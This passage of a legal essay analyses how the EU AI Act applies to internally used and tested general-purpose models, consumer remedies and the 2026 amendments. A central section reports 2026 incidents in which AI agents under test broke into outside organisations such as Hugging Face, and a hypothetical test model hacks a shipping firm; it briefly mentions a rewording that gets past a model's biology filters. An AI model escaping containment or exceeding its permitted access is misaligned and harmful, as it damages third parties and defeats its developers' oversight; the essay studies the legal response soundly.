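However, covering an internal coding agent as an AI system would impose few duties on its developer, because the agent is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The duties on catastrophic risk are in Chapter V and apply only if the model inside the agent counts as placed on the market.

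Pistillo's main argument for this relies on recital 97, under which a model "should be considered to be placed on the market" if its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Companies nearly always use their models inside systems, because a model without an interface, tools and permissions can't do much. The European Commission similarly says that AI agents typically contain a general-purpose model and count as systems because they usually have some form of interface. On this argument, the Lyon company places its model on the market in July, when the engineers start using their assistant, not in October.

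He adds that any other result would be perverse, because the Act would then cover internal systems built on narrow models but exclude those built on general-purpose models, which are usually more capable and more dangerous. This argument is weaker than it looks, because even if an internal model falls outside Chapter V, nothing in the Act removes the system around it from the rules on systems. The gap would still be serious, but it would affect only the duties for models.

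The Commission's guidelines give Pistillo some official support. They include a model's use for internal processes in their examples of placing on the market.

### The exclusions for research and testing

Article 2(6) excludes systems and models that a company specifically developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and development. Pistillo reads this narrowly, so that a model is not excluded if the company also plans to sell it or if it helps the legal department as well as the researchers. Recital 25 confirms that other systems remain covered even if people use them for research.

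The meaning of "scientific" is less clear, because Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from product-oriented research but the Act defines neither. Pistillo turns to REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which makes a similar distinction. Under REACH, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research includes scaling up production in a pilot plant.

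He takes two criteria from this comparison, the scale of the research and its purpose. Training a small model to behave deceptively and then studying whether safety training removes the deception would be scientific research. Finding a way to use chips more efficiently when training commercial models would be product-oriented. A company that used a model to design its next product could therefore not rely on Article 2(6).

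Pistillo admits that neither criterion is reliable. The Large Hadron Collider is a scientific project on a very large scale, and EU data-protection law counts technological development and privately funded research as scientific, without any limit on scale. Purpose can also change, for instance when a company discovers a new training method out of curiosity and later builds a product with it. But the chemical rules suggest a reason for an exemption, which is that laboratory work needs fewer rules if the laboratory contains the danger. An AI agent that can reach the internet is not contained in this way.

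*Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) raises a different worry about the exclusion, warning that academic researchers may fall under the Act when they publish models or code alongside their papers on sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face. It would be strange if a university lost its exemption by sharing a small model while a company escaped Chapter V by keeping a much more powerful one to itself. This can happen when a law's duties depend on placing a product on the market, because a model's capabilities matter only after someone has supplied it.

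The exclusion in Article 2(8) depends on timing, not purpose. Pistillo argues that it covers work on a model before any deployment, including internal deployment. On that reading, the exclusion would end for the Lyon company in July, when it deploys the coding assistant. Pistillo leaves open whether the exclusion covers all the planning, pre-training and later training before deployment or only some of it.

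He reconciles these provisions by treating the development and testing of a model as outside the Act. On his reading, using the model inside the company as part of a system brings both the system and the model within the Act, unless the company built and uses the model only for science.

### From an internal system to a marketed model

Pistillo's argument is weakest where it moves from the internal system to the marketed model. Recital 97 also says that the duties for models should "in any case" not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect the rights of natural persons. Pistillo quotes this passage in a footnote but leaves it out of his reconciliation. The guidelines attach the same conditions to their example of internal use, so they support him only when a process is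 essential to a product or service or affects people's rights.

Pistillo is also inconsistent about whether a recital can change what the articles say. Recital 109 seems to exempt anyone who uses a model for scientific research, and he rejects that reading because a recital cannot depart from the articles. But Article 2(1) covers only placing models on the market, not putting them into service, and he uses recital 97 to add the latter. If he replied that recital 97 only explains what placing on the market means, he would also have to accept its explanation that purely internal processes are excluded.

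A narrower version of his conclusion still holds. If a company uses a model to write most of the code for its commercial products, or to produce the training data for its next model, the model may well be essential for providing a product to third parties, while a model that sorts the company's own invoices is not. Most cases will fall in between, and "essential" presumably means more than useful. A company could argue that its model isn't essential because its engineers managed without it a year ago, but this will be less convincing the more development work it hands over to the model.

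The condition on rights could also cover some internal uses. A model that ranks the company's own job applicants affects their rights, even though no customer sees it. Such a use has little to do with catastrophic risk, but once the model was covered, its provider would have to assess all its systemic risks.

### The break-ins of 2026

According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, between 11 and 13 July, while the company was testing their cybersecurity abilities. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests, the earliest of which took place in April. Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) covers both disclosures.

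The legal position depends on whether each model was already on the EU market. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during tests. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the article, the incidents happened before the models reached the EU market. This summary oversimplifies Anthropic's case, since Anadolu Agency reported that the company's disclosure concerned Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model.

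Anthropic had released Opus 4.7 to the public by the end of May 2026, presumably including customers in the EU. If the model broke into an organisation after the release, it was already on the market when it was being tested. If the break-in happened in April, the exact date is needed to tell whether the model was on the market yet.

Mythos 5 is harder to classify. In June, Anthropic published its system card, which describes the model's abilities and risks. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos because of American export controls. This suggests that access from Europe was limited, but officials and paying customers may get access at different times. The internal model was probably not on any market.

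According to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, two OpenAI models powered the agent that compromised Hugging Face. The two may have had different legal positions. If either was on sale in the EU, or came from the same pre-training run as a model on sale there, OpenAI would find it harder to rely on the exclusion for testing. The Commission would have to establish whether either condition was met before it could decide on the attack.

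### The case that testing is exempt

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He said its drafters had not foreseen agents escaping during tests, and that it was "a bit of a stretch" to say an escaped agent had been put into service.

The wording of the Act supports him. The exemption in Article 2(8) covers "any" testing before a model reaches the market. Placing on the market and putting into service both require someone to supply something, and a developer that loses control of an agent has not supplied it to anyone.

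Huijts similarly argues in *Pacing Frontier AI Models* that the Act generally excludes internal research models and testing before marketing, so incidents in test environments may not be covered. He adds that the Digital Services Act would not help much either, because an internal model is not part of the online service that the law regulates.

Four members of the European Parliament also read the Act this way, although they dislike the result. They say that its rules don't apply to research, testing or development, and that Europeans are therefore unprotected. One of them, Brando Benifei, was a lead negotiator on the Act. His later opinion doesn't bind a court, but it's awkward for the Commission that he shares the lawyers' reading.

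### The Commission's case

The Commission has given more than one version of its position. An official who spoke anonymously to Euronews said the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase. But the official said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and then affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, where the attack affected customers in the EU. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, went further, saying the Commission could enforce the law "starting from the testing phase" after a loss of control that affects the internal market, according to The New Indian Express.

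Both versions make the Act's scope depend on the effects of an incident, but Article 2 doesn't do this for models. An impact on the EU market is part of the definition of systemic risk, which determines the dangers a provider must assess, not whether a company is a provider with duties. The closest rule in Article 2 concerns output used in the EU, but it covers systems, not models, and the victims of a break-in are not using the agent's output in any normal sense.

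The Commission compares the escape to a virus getting out of a laboratory. The comparison describes the danger well but doesn't help the Commission's legal argument, because EU law already regulates genetically modified microbes inside the laboratory. Directive 2009/41, which the EU adopted under its environmental powers, requires laboratories to assess the risks of such microbes, contain them and report accidents, even if they never sell anything. A separate directive, adopted under the EU's internal-market powers, covers the sale of genetically modified organisms and their deliberate release. The AI Act resembles the second directive more than the first.

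Another possible argument is that an agent inside a real company's network is being tested in real-world conditions, which the end of Article 2(8) leaves outside the exclusion. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check compliance. An accident during a test that was supposed to stay in a simulation doesn't fit that definition well. The argument would be stronger if a company had knowingly given an agent access to the live internet.

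The Commission's best argument is that the break-ins show a failure to assess and reduce risk. Bloomberg's sources suggested in December that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the Act's exemptions. This argument relies on Article 55, which includes risks from development, and on the lifecycle described in the guidelines. It does not require treating an escape as placing the model on the market, but it applies only if the model is already on the market or reaches it later.

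The argument can also rest on models that were not involved in the break-ins. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell models with systemic risk in the EU, and probably test them with much of the same equipment and staff. The Commission can reasonably ask whether a company that failed to contain one model has adequate protection for the others. It did something like this in its first requests for information. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security questions covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

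The companies would surely also object that a fine for the break-ins themselves would violate the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which prohibits a heavier penalty than the one that applied at the time of the offence. The break-ins became public in July 2026, when the duties for models already applied but the Commission could not yet impose fines. The Commission would be safer relying on failures that continued after 2 August, such as a risk assessment that a company never corrected.

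No decision had settled the dispute by early December 2026. If the Commission opens formal proceedings, it will have to say which models it considers covered and why, but only the EU courts can give a final answer.

### Three versions of the same break-in

Suppose the Lyon company tests a model's hacking abilities without its safeguards, and the model breaks into the network of a shipping firm in Rotterdam.

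If the model has been on sale in the EU for six months, the Act almost certainly applies, because Article 2(8) exempts only activity before a model reaches the market. The company should not succeed in arguing that the version without safeguards is a different model that it has never sold, because the guidelines treat later versions as the same model and the Code calls for providers to test models without their safeguards. The company would have to report a serious incident within the usual deadlines. The Commission would still have to show that the company's precautions were inadequate, since even careful precautions can fail. But a break-in at an outside firm would be strong evidence that they were inadequate.

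If the break-in happens in July and the company releases the model in October, the Commission probably can't order it to change the tests in July, unless the company already uses the model internally in a way that recital 97 covers. From October the company must justify the model's entire development, and its Model Report would have to explain what went wrong and why the risk is now acceptable. The company would probably escape a fine if it had investigated the break-in and repaired its test environment, but probably not if it left the break-in out of the report. It could avoid the problem by releasing the model only outside the EU.

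Chapter V probably doesn't apply to a model that the company never sells and uses only for research and tests. The Commission would have a better case if staff in Lyon also used the model to build the company's commercial products, because the model might then be essential for providing them. If the break-in exposed personal data, the company could no longer claim that the model's use left people's rights unaffected. That would remove a reason for excluding the model, but the Commission would still need to show that the company had placed it on the market.

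Chapter V would almost certainly not cover a developer in California that used the model only there, even though the victim was in Rotterdam. Extending the chapter to that developer might also exceed what Article 114 allows.

In the last version, the shipping firm could still have legal protection under criminal law on hacking, data-protection law and ordinary civil liability, although each would be difficult to apply in its own way when nobody intended the break-in. But none of these laws requires a company to estimate, before a test, how likely it is to lose control of its model.

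Legislators could close most of this gap with a short amendment. Article 2(1) would need to cover providers that put a general-purpose model with systemic risk into service for their own use in the EU, and Article 2(8) would need an exception for tests of such models. The second change matters more for the break-ins, because the companies were testing the models, not using them for work. Article 55 would hardly need to change, since it already mentions risks from development.

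## Consumer protection: what it adds to the model duties and whether it won support for them

The AI Act lets the Commission fine model providers, but it gives people harmed by a model no right to compensation. They have to rely on other laws, many of them consumer protection laws. Consumer protection is also a popular cause, so it may have helped win votes for the model duties even if it does little to enforce them.

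Article 169 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU requires the EU to contribute to protecting consumers' health, safety and economic interests, and to promote their rights to information, to education and to organise themselves. EU laws usually define a consumer as a person acting for purposes outside their trade or profession. Article 169 mostly relies on Article 114 for binding common rules, so much of consumer law has the same legal basis as the AI Act.

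Consumer protection and product safety overlap in the General Product Safety Regulation of 2023. It requires businesses to sell only safe products, and it measures safety by the risk to consumers. It covers products meant for consumers and products they are likely to use anyway, such as a builder's nail gun sold in a DIY shop. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 166*, the regulation also contributes to the safety of AI systems related to products that the AI Act does not treat as high-risk.

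The talking bear shows how the three kinds of protection differ. If it stops talking after a month, consumer protection lets the buyer demand a repair or a refund, even if the bear is safe. If its battery burns a visiting child, the problem is one of product safety, even though the child's family never bought the bear. If the language model behind the bear's answers also helps a stranger make a pathogen, the danger is to society at large, including people who have never seen the bear.

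Articles 53 and 55 do little for consumers as such. Article 53 mainly serves regulators, companies that build on a model, and copyright owners who want to know what the developer trained it on. Article 55 protects society at large, and people benefit from it in the same way whether or not they use chatbots. The definition of systemic risk doesn't mention consumers. Article 55's methods, such as risk assessment and corrective measures, partly come from product safety.

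Recital 9, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, preserves the remedies that consumers and other people already have under EU law, including compensation for defective products. The table lists the main existing and new routes to a remedy.

| Remedy | Who can use it | Against whom | Can it work before harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint to the AI Office (Article 85) | Anyone | Providers and deployers of the AI systems it supervises | Yes, but the Commission excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55 |
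| Complaint by a downstream provider (Article 89) | Companies that build systems on a model | The model's provider | Yes |
| Whistleblower report | People with a professional connection to the provider | Model providers and some system providers | Yes |
| Collective action (Directive 2020/1828) | Organisations that member states have designated | Businesses | Yes, though nobody has established that it works for Article 55 |
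| Product liability claim (Directive 2024/2853) | Injured people, their heirs and insurers | Manufacturers, importers and some others | Only by deterrence |

### Complaints to the AI Office

Article 85, reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, lets anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement of the Act complain to the relevant market surveillance authority. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the article doesn't entitle the complainant to a decision. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, lists consumers and public-interest organisations among those who can use the AI Office's online form for such complaints. Complainants must give their names.

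The form covers only the AI systems that the Office supervises. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* says not to use the form for infringements of Articles 53 to 55. A ChatGPT user can therefore complain through it that the chatbot manipulates people, but not that OpenAI failed to assess whether the underlying model could help with a biological weapon.

This restriction is not obvious from Article 85, which refers to infringements of the Act in general. The Commission can defend it, because Article 85 concerns market surveillance authorities, which deal with systems, and Article 89 provides a separate complaint about models. In practice the restriction matters less than it might seem, because people with no formal right to complain can still write to the Commission about a dangerous model, and officials can act on what they learn.

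Article 89(2) gives that right to downstream providers, the companies that build AI systems on general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), the company must explain why it qualifies, give reasons for the complaint and email a signed form. The complaint can concern any duty in Articles 53 to 55, including risk mitigation, but only if the model's provider has placed it on the EU market, so this channel also excludes models that developers keep to themselves.

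A downstream provider could notice a danger before anyone is hurt. Suppose a company has built a tutoring app on the Lyon company's model, and its staff find that a simple change of wording gets past the biology filters. They could tell the Commission the same day, but their company depends on the Lyon provider and can't complain anonymously. PPC Land notes that the Commission keeps the file for ten years after closing it, and that the model provider can see it when defending itself. Many companies would probably prefer to report the flaw to their supplier and hope it gets fixed.

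Consumer groups may be able to get around the restriction by becoming downstream providers themselves. The Act sets no minimum size for a downstream provider, and a provider can supply its system free of charge. A consumer association would seem to qualify if it used the Lyon company's model to build a chatbot that helped the public write complaint letters. The Commission might object if the chatbot were only a pretext, but it would have trouble rejecting an association that really ran the service.

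The whistleblower tool is more promising for catastrophic risks, although it has little to do with consumers. Employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies can use it anonymously (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). An engineer may see an alarming test result months before customers can see the finished model.

### Collective actions

Directive 2020/1828 lets organisations designated by member states, typically consumer associations, sue businesses on behalf of consumers. They can ask a court to stop an unlawful practice or award redress, such as compensation or refunds. The directive applies only when a business infringes a law listed in its annex and the infringement harms or may harm consumers' collective interests.

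The European Commission's *Article 110* shows that the AI Act adds itself to that list. The annex includes the whole Act, although it includes only parts of some other laws. Read literally, this would let a consumer association sue a provider for breaching Article 55. The association would not have to prove consumer loss or fault by the company to get an order stopping the infringement. This is the only remedy that might let an organisation outside the industry take a model provider to court over its risk assessment before a disaster.

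A provider would have two good arguments against such a claim. The first is that Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive powers to supervise and enforce Chapter V, which leaves no role for national courts. The association could reply that Article 88 excludes national regulators but not private claimants. The Commission is also the sole enforcer of the Digital Markets Act, which expressly allows collective actions by consumers. The AI Act has only the entry in the annex, which is less clear.

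The provider would also argue that Article 55 protects the public, so a breach doesn't harm people as consumers. This is harder to rebut for a pathogen than for other systemic risks. An association would have a better chance if it claimed that a provider had done nothing to stop its chatbot from manipulating users on a very large scale. Even then, it would need evidence about the provider's internal tests. The directive lets courts order disclosure, but the association would first have to show that it had a plausible case.

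Compensation is also harder to claim because the directive creates a procedure but no new right to damages. The association would have to base its claim on another law, such as the one on defective products.

### Liability for defective products

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* replaces a product liability law from 1985. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and it expressly covers software. Unlike product safety law, which is meant to prevent injuries, product liability law makes somebody pay for them afterwards.

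The directive protects any natural person, whether or not that person bought or used the product. A claimant must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but need not prove that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If a defective model makes an app defective, the developer and the app's maker can each be liable for all of the damage.

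People can claim under the directive only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data. It excludes property used only for work and data used for professional purposes. Companies cannot claim for their own losses, so the shipping firm in Rotterdam would get nothing for its damaged network, though an employee injured by the break-in might have a claim.

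The directive is wider than Chapter V in one respect, since a developer could be liable for an injury caused by a model that it uses only internally, even if Chapter V never applied to that model. Under the directive, a manufacturer includes someone who develops a product for their own use, and a company puts a product into service when it first uses it in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. The directive does exempt free and open-source software that developers supply outside any commercial activity.

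In September 2022 the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on a company's fault. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had led to the harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. Because the proposal dealt with AI systems, its withdrawal affects the model duties only indirectly. But the directive could have helped victims whom product liability excludes, such as the shipping firm. They now depend on each member state's ordinary fault rules.

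### A fraud and an epidemic

Suppose a pensioner in Ghent asks a chatbot where to invest her savings. It recommends a fake trading site, and she loses €8,000. The company that runs the chatbot also developed its model.

A consumer who loses money by following a chatbot's wrong financial advice can complain to the AI Office, but she would have to identify an infringement, such as a failure to make clear that she was talking to a machine or the use of manipulative techniques that the Act prohibits, and a confident wrong answer is neither of these. Product liability law doesn't help her, because she suffered no injury or damage to property. Her best chance is ordinary consumer law. If the company advertised its chatbot as a reliable financial adviser, it may have misled her, and EU law on unfair commercial practices allows her to seek compensation. If thousands of people lost money in the same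 way, a consumer association could sue for all of them, and neither claim would depend on the duties for general-purpose models in Chapter V of the Act.

Suppose criminals use the Lyon company's model to develop a pathogen that kills 40,000 people in the EU. Consumer law on advertising and refunds would not help the victims' families, most of whom never used the model, but they could bring product liability claims. If a defect in the model contributed to the deaths, the directive also prevents the company from reducing its liability on the grounds that criminals contributed too.

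The main dispute would be whether the model was defective. The company would argue that the model gave accurate answers and so worked as designed. The families would reply that the public is entitled to expect effective safeguards on a model that can do this. Their case would be much stronger if they could show that the company had breached Article 55, because a court must presume a defect if a product breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to protect against the kind of damage suffered.

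It is unclear whether Article 55 counts as such a requirement. It obliges the provider to reduce risks to public health, which is surely meant to prevent deaths from a pathogen. But it regulates what the provider does and sets no standard that the model must meet, while the directive refers to products that fail to comply. Whether Article 55 counts could depend on the AI Act's description as a product-safety law.

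The families would also have to prove a link between the model and the deaths, even though the criminals might have succeeded without it. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court can presume the link once the families show that it is likely. The company could try to rebut that presumption. It could also escape liability by proving that the state of scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although its own tests for biological risk would make that hard.

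If the families won, the company would run out of money. At an assumed €500,000 for each death, the claims would total €20 billion, before anything for the survivors. The directive does not allow national law to limit the company's liability, but a bankrupt company can't pay. Member states may set up compensation schemes for such cases, preferably without public money, but are not required to.

The threat of such claims can influence a company before any harm occurs, but it weakens as the harm grows. A company worth €5 billion loses the same €5 billion whether it owes victims €20 billion or €2 trillion. Liability gives it a strong reason to prevent accidents it could pay for but too little additional reason to prevent catastrophes, so duties that apply before release are needed.

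### Which arguments won support for Chapter V

The Act's recitals give several reasons for the model duties, and consumer protection is not prominent among them. Recital 101 justifies the documentation duties by model developers' position in the value chain, since other companies need to understand the models they build on. The recitals on copyright refer to the interests of authors and other rights holders. Recital 110 cites dangers to the public at large as grounds for the systemic-risk duties, including a chain of events that could affect an entire city. Smuha identifies two concerns behind the Act as a whole, neither of them specific to consumers: harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and the prospect of diverging national rules.

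Consumer groups wanted rules for these models. In March 2023 BEUC, which represents consumer associations across Europe, called for authorities to investigate ChatGPT and similar chatbots because it feared they would deceive and manipulate people. But after the December 2023 deal on the Act, it complained that the law relied too much on companies' goodwill and that chatbots such as ChatGPT would still lack adequate safeguards. If the consumer movement had been the main force behind Chapter V, it would probably have been happier with the result and obtained more provisions on fraud and manipulation than on self-copying models.

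AI-safety organisations asked for something closer to what the Act contains. The Future of Life Institute had campaigned since 2021 for the Act to cover general-purpose AI. In March 2023 it published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In April a group of members of the European Parliament, including the Act's lead negotiators Brando Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache, replied with their own letter. They found some of the warnings alarmist but shared the concern about very powerful AI, and promised rules designed for foundation models.

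This is the most direct evidence of what moved the negotiators, and it concerns the speed and power of the new models. Further evidence came that September, when Commission president Ursula von der Leyen quoted a statement by AI researchers and executives that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In November the EU signed a declaration at the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England. The declaration covered risks involving cybersecurity, biotechnology and loss of control, and the dangers that legislators then added in recital 110 closely resemble that list.

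Votes on the bill are less informative because members could have supported it for many different reasons. Parliament approved its amendments in June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, but members were voting on hundreds of provisions at once, including bans on biometric surveillance that attracted far more public attention in some countries.

The arrival of ChatGPT probably explains why the Act has a chapter on general-purpose models, and warnings of extreme risk probably explain the form of its heaviest duties. The two causes are hard to separate, since ChatGPT also made the warnings more believable. More than 150 European executives, from companies such as Renault and Siemens, were also reacting to rules for generative AI when they argued in a letter that Parliament's version would damage competitiveness.

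Product-safety arguments were used both for and against the model duties. Providers of AI systems refused to answer for risks inside models built by others. This is a familiar complaint in product law about who in the supply chain should pay, and it helps to explain Article 53. But France, Germany and Italy used the logic of product regulation to oppose binding duties for models.

No statement from the negotiations shows that the product-safety form changed anyone's vote, though it may plausibly have made duties about catastrophe acceptable to politicians who would never have voted for a law on human extinction. The bill was also a convenient place to put these duties because it had already been under negotiation for two years. But California's experience suggests that the product-safety form wasn't essential. The state's governor vetoed one bill on catastrophic AI risk in 2024 and signed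 another, SB 53, a year later, and neither was presented as a product-safety law.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

The amendments of July 2026 show which of the Act's rules had enough support to survive a second round of lawmaking. The amending regulation, reproduced in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), leaves Articles 51 to 55 unchanged, along with the Commission's powers over model providers and the fines they face. The National Law Review likewise describes the regulation as mainly moving the high-risk deadlines and simplifying procedures.

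Some smaller changes do affect model developers:

- The Commission can no longer give a code of practice "general validity" throughout the EU. It was never clear what this would have meant for companies that refuse to sign, such as Meta.
- Companies that supply a model for use in somebody else's high-risk system already had to agree in writing what information and technical access they would provide. Breaching this duty can now lead to a fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million. This should help the recruitment firm that has to vouch for a model it didn't design, once the high-risk rules apply.
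- The AI Office must receive adequate resources, subject to the normal budget procedure. A recital asks for enough permanent staff with technical expertise.

The new ban on non-consensual sexual images and child sexual abuse material applies even to a system whose provider did not intend such use, if people can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material without significant technical modification and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. The ban therefore depends on what a system can do, much as Chapter V does for models. It would not be hard to write a similar rule for a system that gives instructions for making a pathogen.

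Legislators did not defend this ban as consumer protection either. The recitals describe the images as sexual violence and emphasise women, children and human dignity. When the ban took effect on 2 December 2026, Virkkunen called such images a form of gender-based violence, according to The Brussels Times (2026). The Commission also said that individuals and organisations could enforce the ban directly in court, and asked Google, Apple and Meta the same day what they were doing about "nudification" apps. Yet the amending regulation is again based on Article 114, according to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), so a law's legal basis can evidently differ from the cause that wins votes for it.

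### Why the model duties were left alone

Legislators postponed the high-risk rules, which follow the product template most closely, so presenting rules as product safety probably doesn't protect them. Fear of catastrophe is a more likely source of protection, but the recitals of the amending regulation don't mention it. The break-ins can't explain the decision either, because they became public only after legislators had signed the regulation on 8 July.

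A simpler explanation for why the model duties were not delayed is that they already applied. In July 2025 more than forty European chief executives, including the head of Mistral, asked the Commission for a two-year pause on both the model duties and the high-risk rules. The Commission refused, but that November it proposed delaying the high-risk rules. By then the model duties had applied for three months. The official reasons for delay, missing standards and unprepared national authorities, also didn't fit the model duties, which had a finished Code of Practice and a single European supervisor.

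But the Future of Life Institute's text shows that legislators also weakened a duty already in force. Since February 2025, companies had been required to ensure that their staff understand AI. They now have to take measures to support their staff's knowledge, with no particular level required. The reason given in the recital is that the old duty was a burden, particularly for smaller enterprises.

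This suggests that the number of companies affected mattered. The staff-training duty applied to every business that provided or deployed AI, and the high-risk rules will apply to many European manufacturers, software firms and public bodies. Very few companies, most of them American, have the heaviest model duties. Small groups of rich companies can lobby very effectively, so their number alone isn't a full explanation, but easing their duties would have done little for the small European businesses mentioned repeatedly in the recitals.

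The best explanation is probably that few European companies stood to gain from a delay and the usual excuse for one was missing. The break-ins have since made a retreat less attractive. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post, and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. The political position could still change if the 10^25 threshold stays where it is, because as more European developers cross it, the model duties will face the kind of opponents that the high-risk rules already have.
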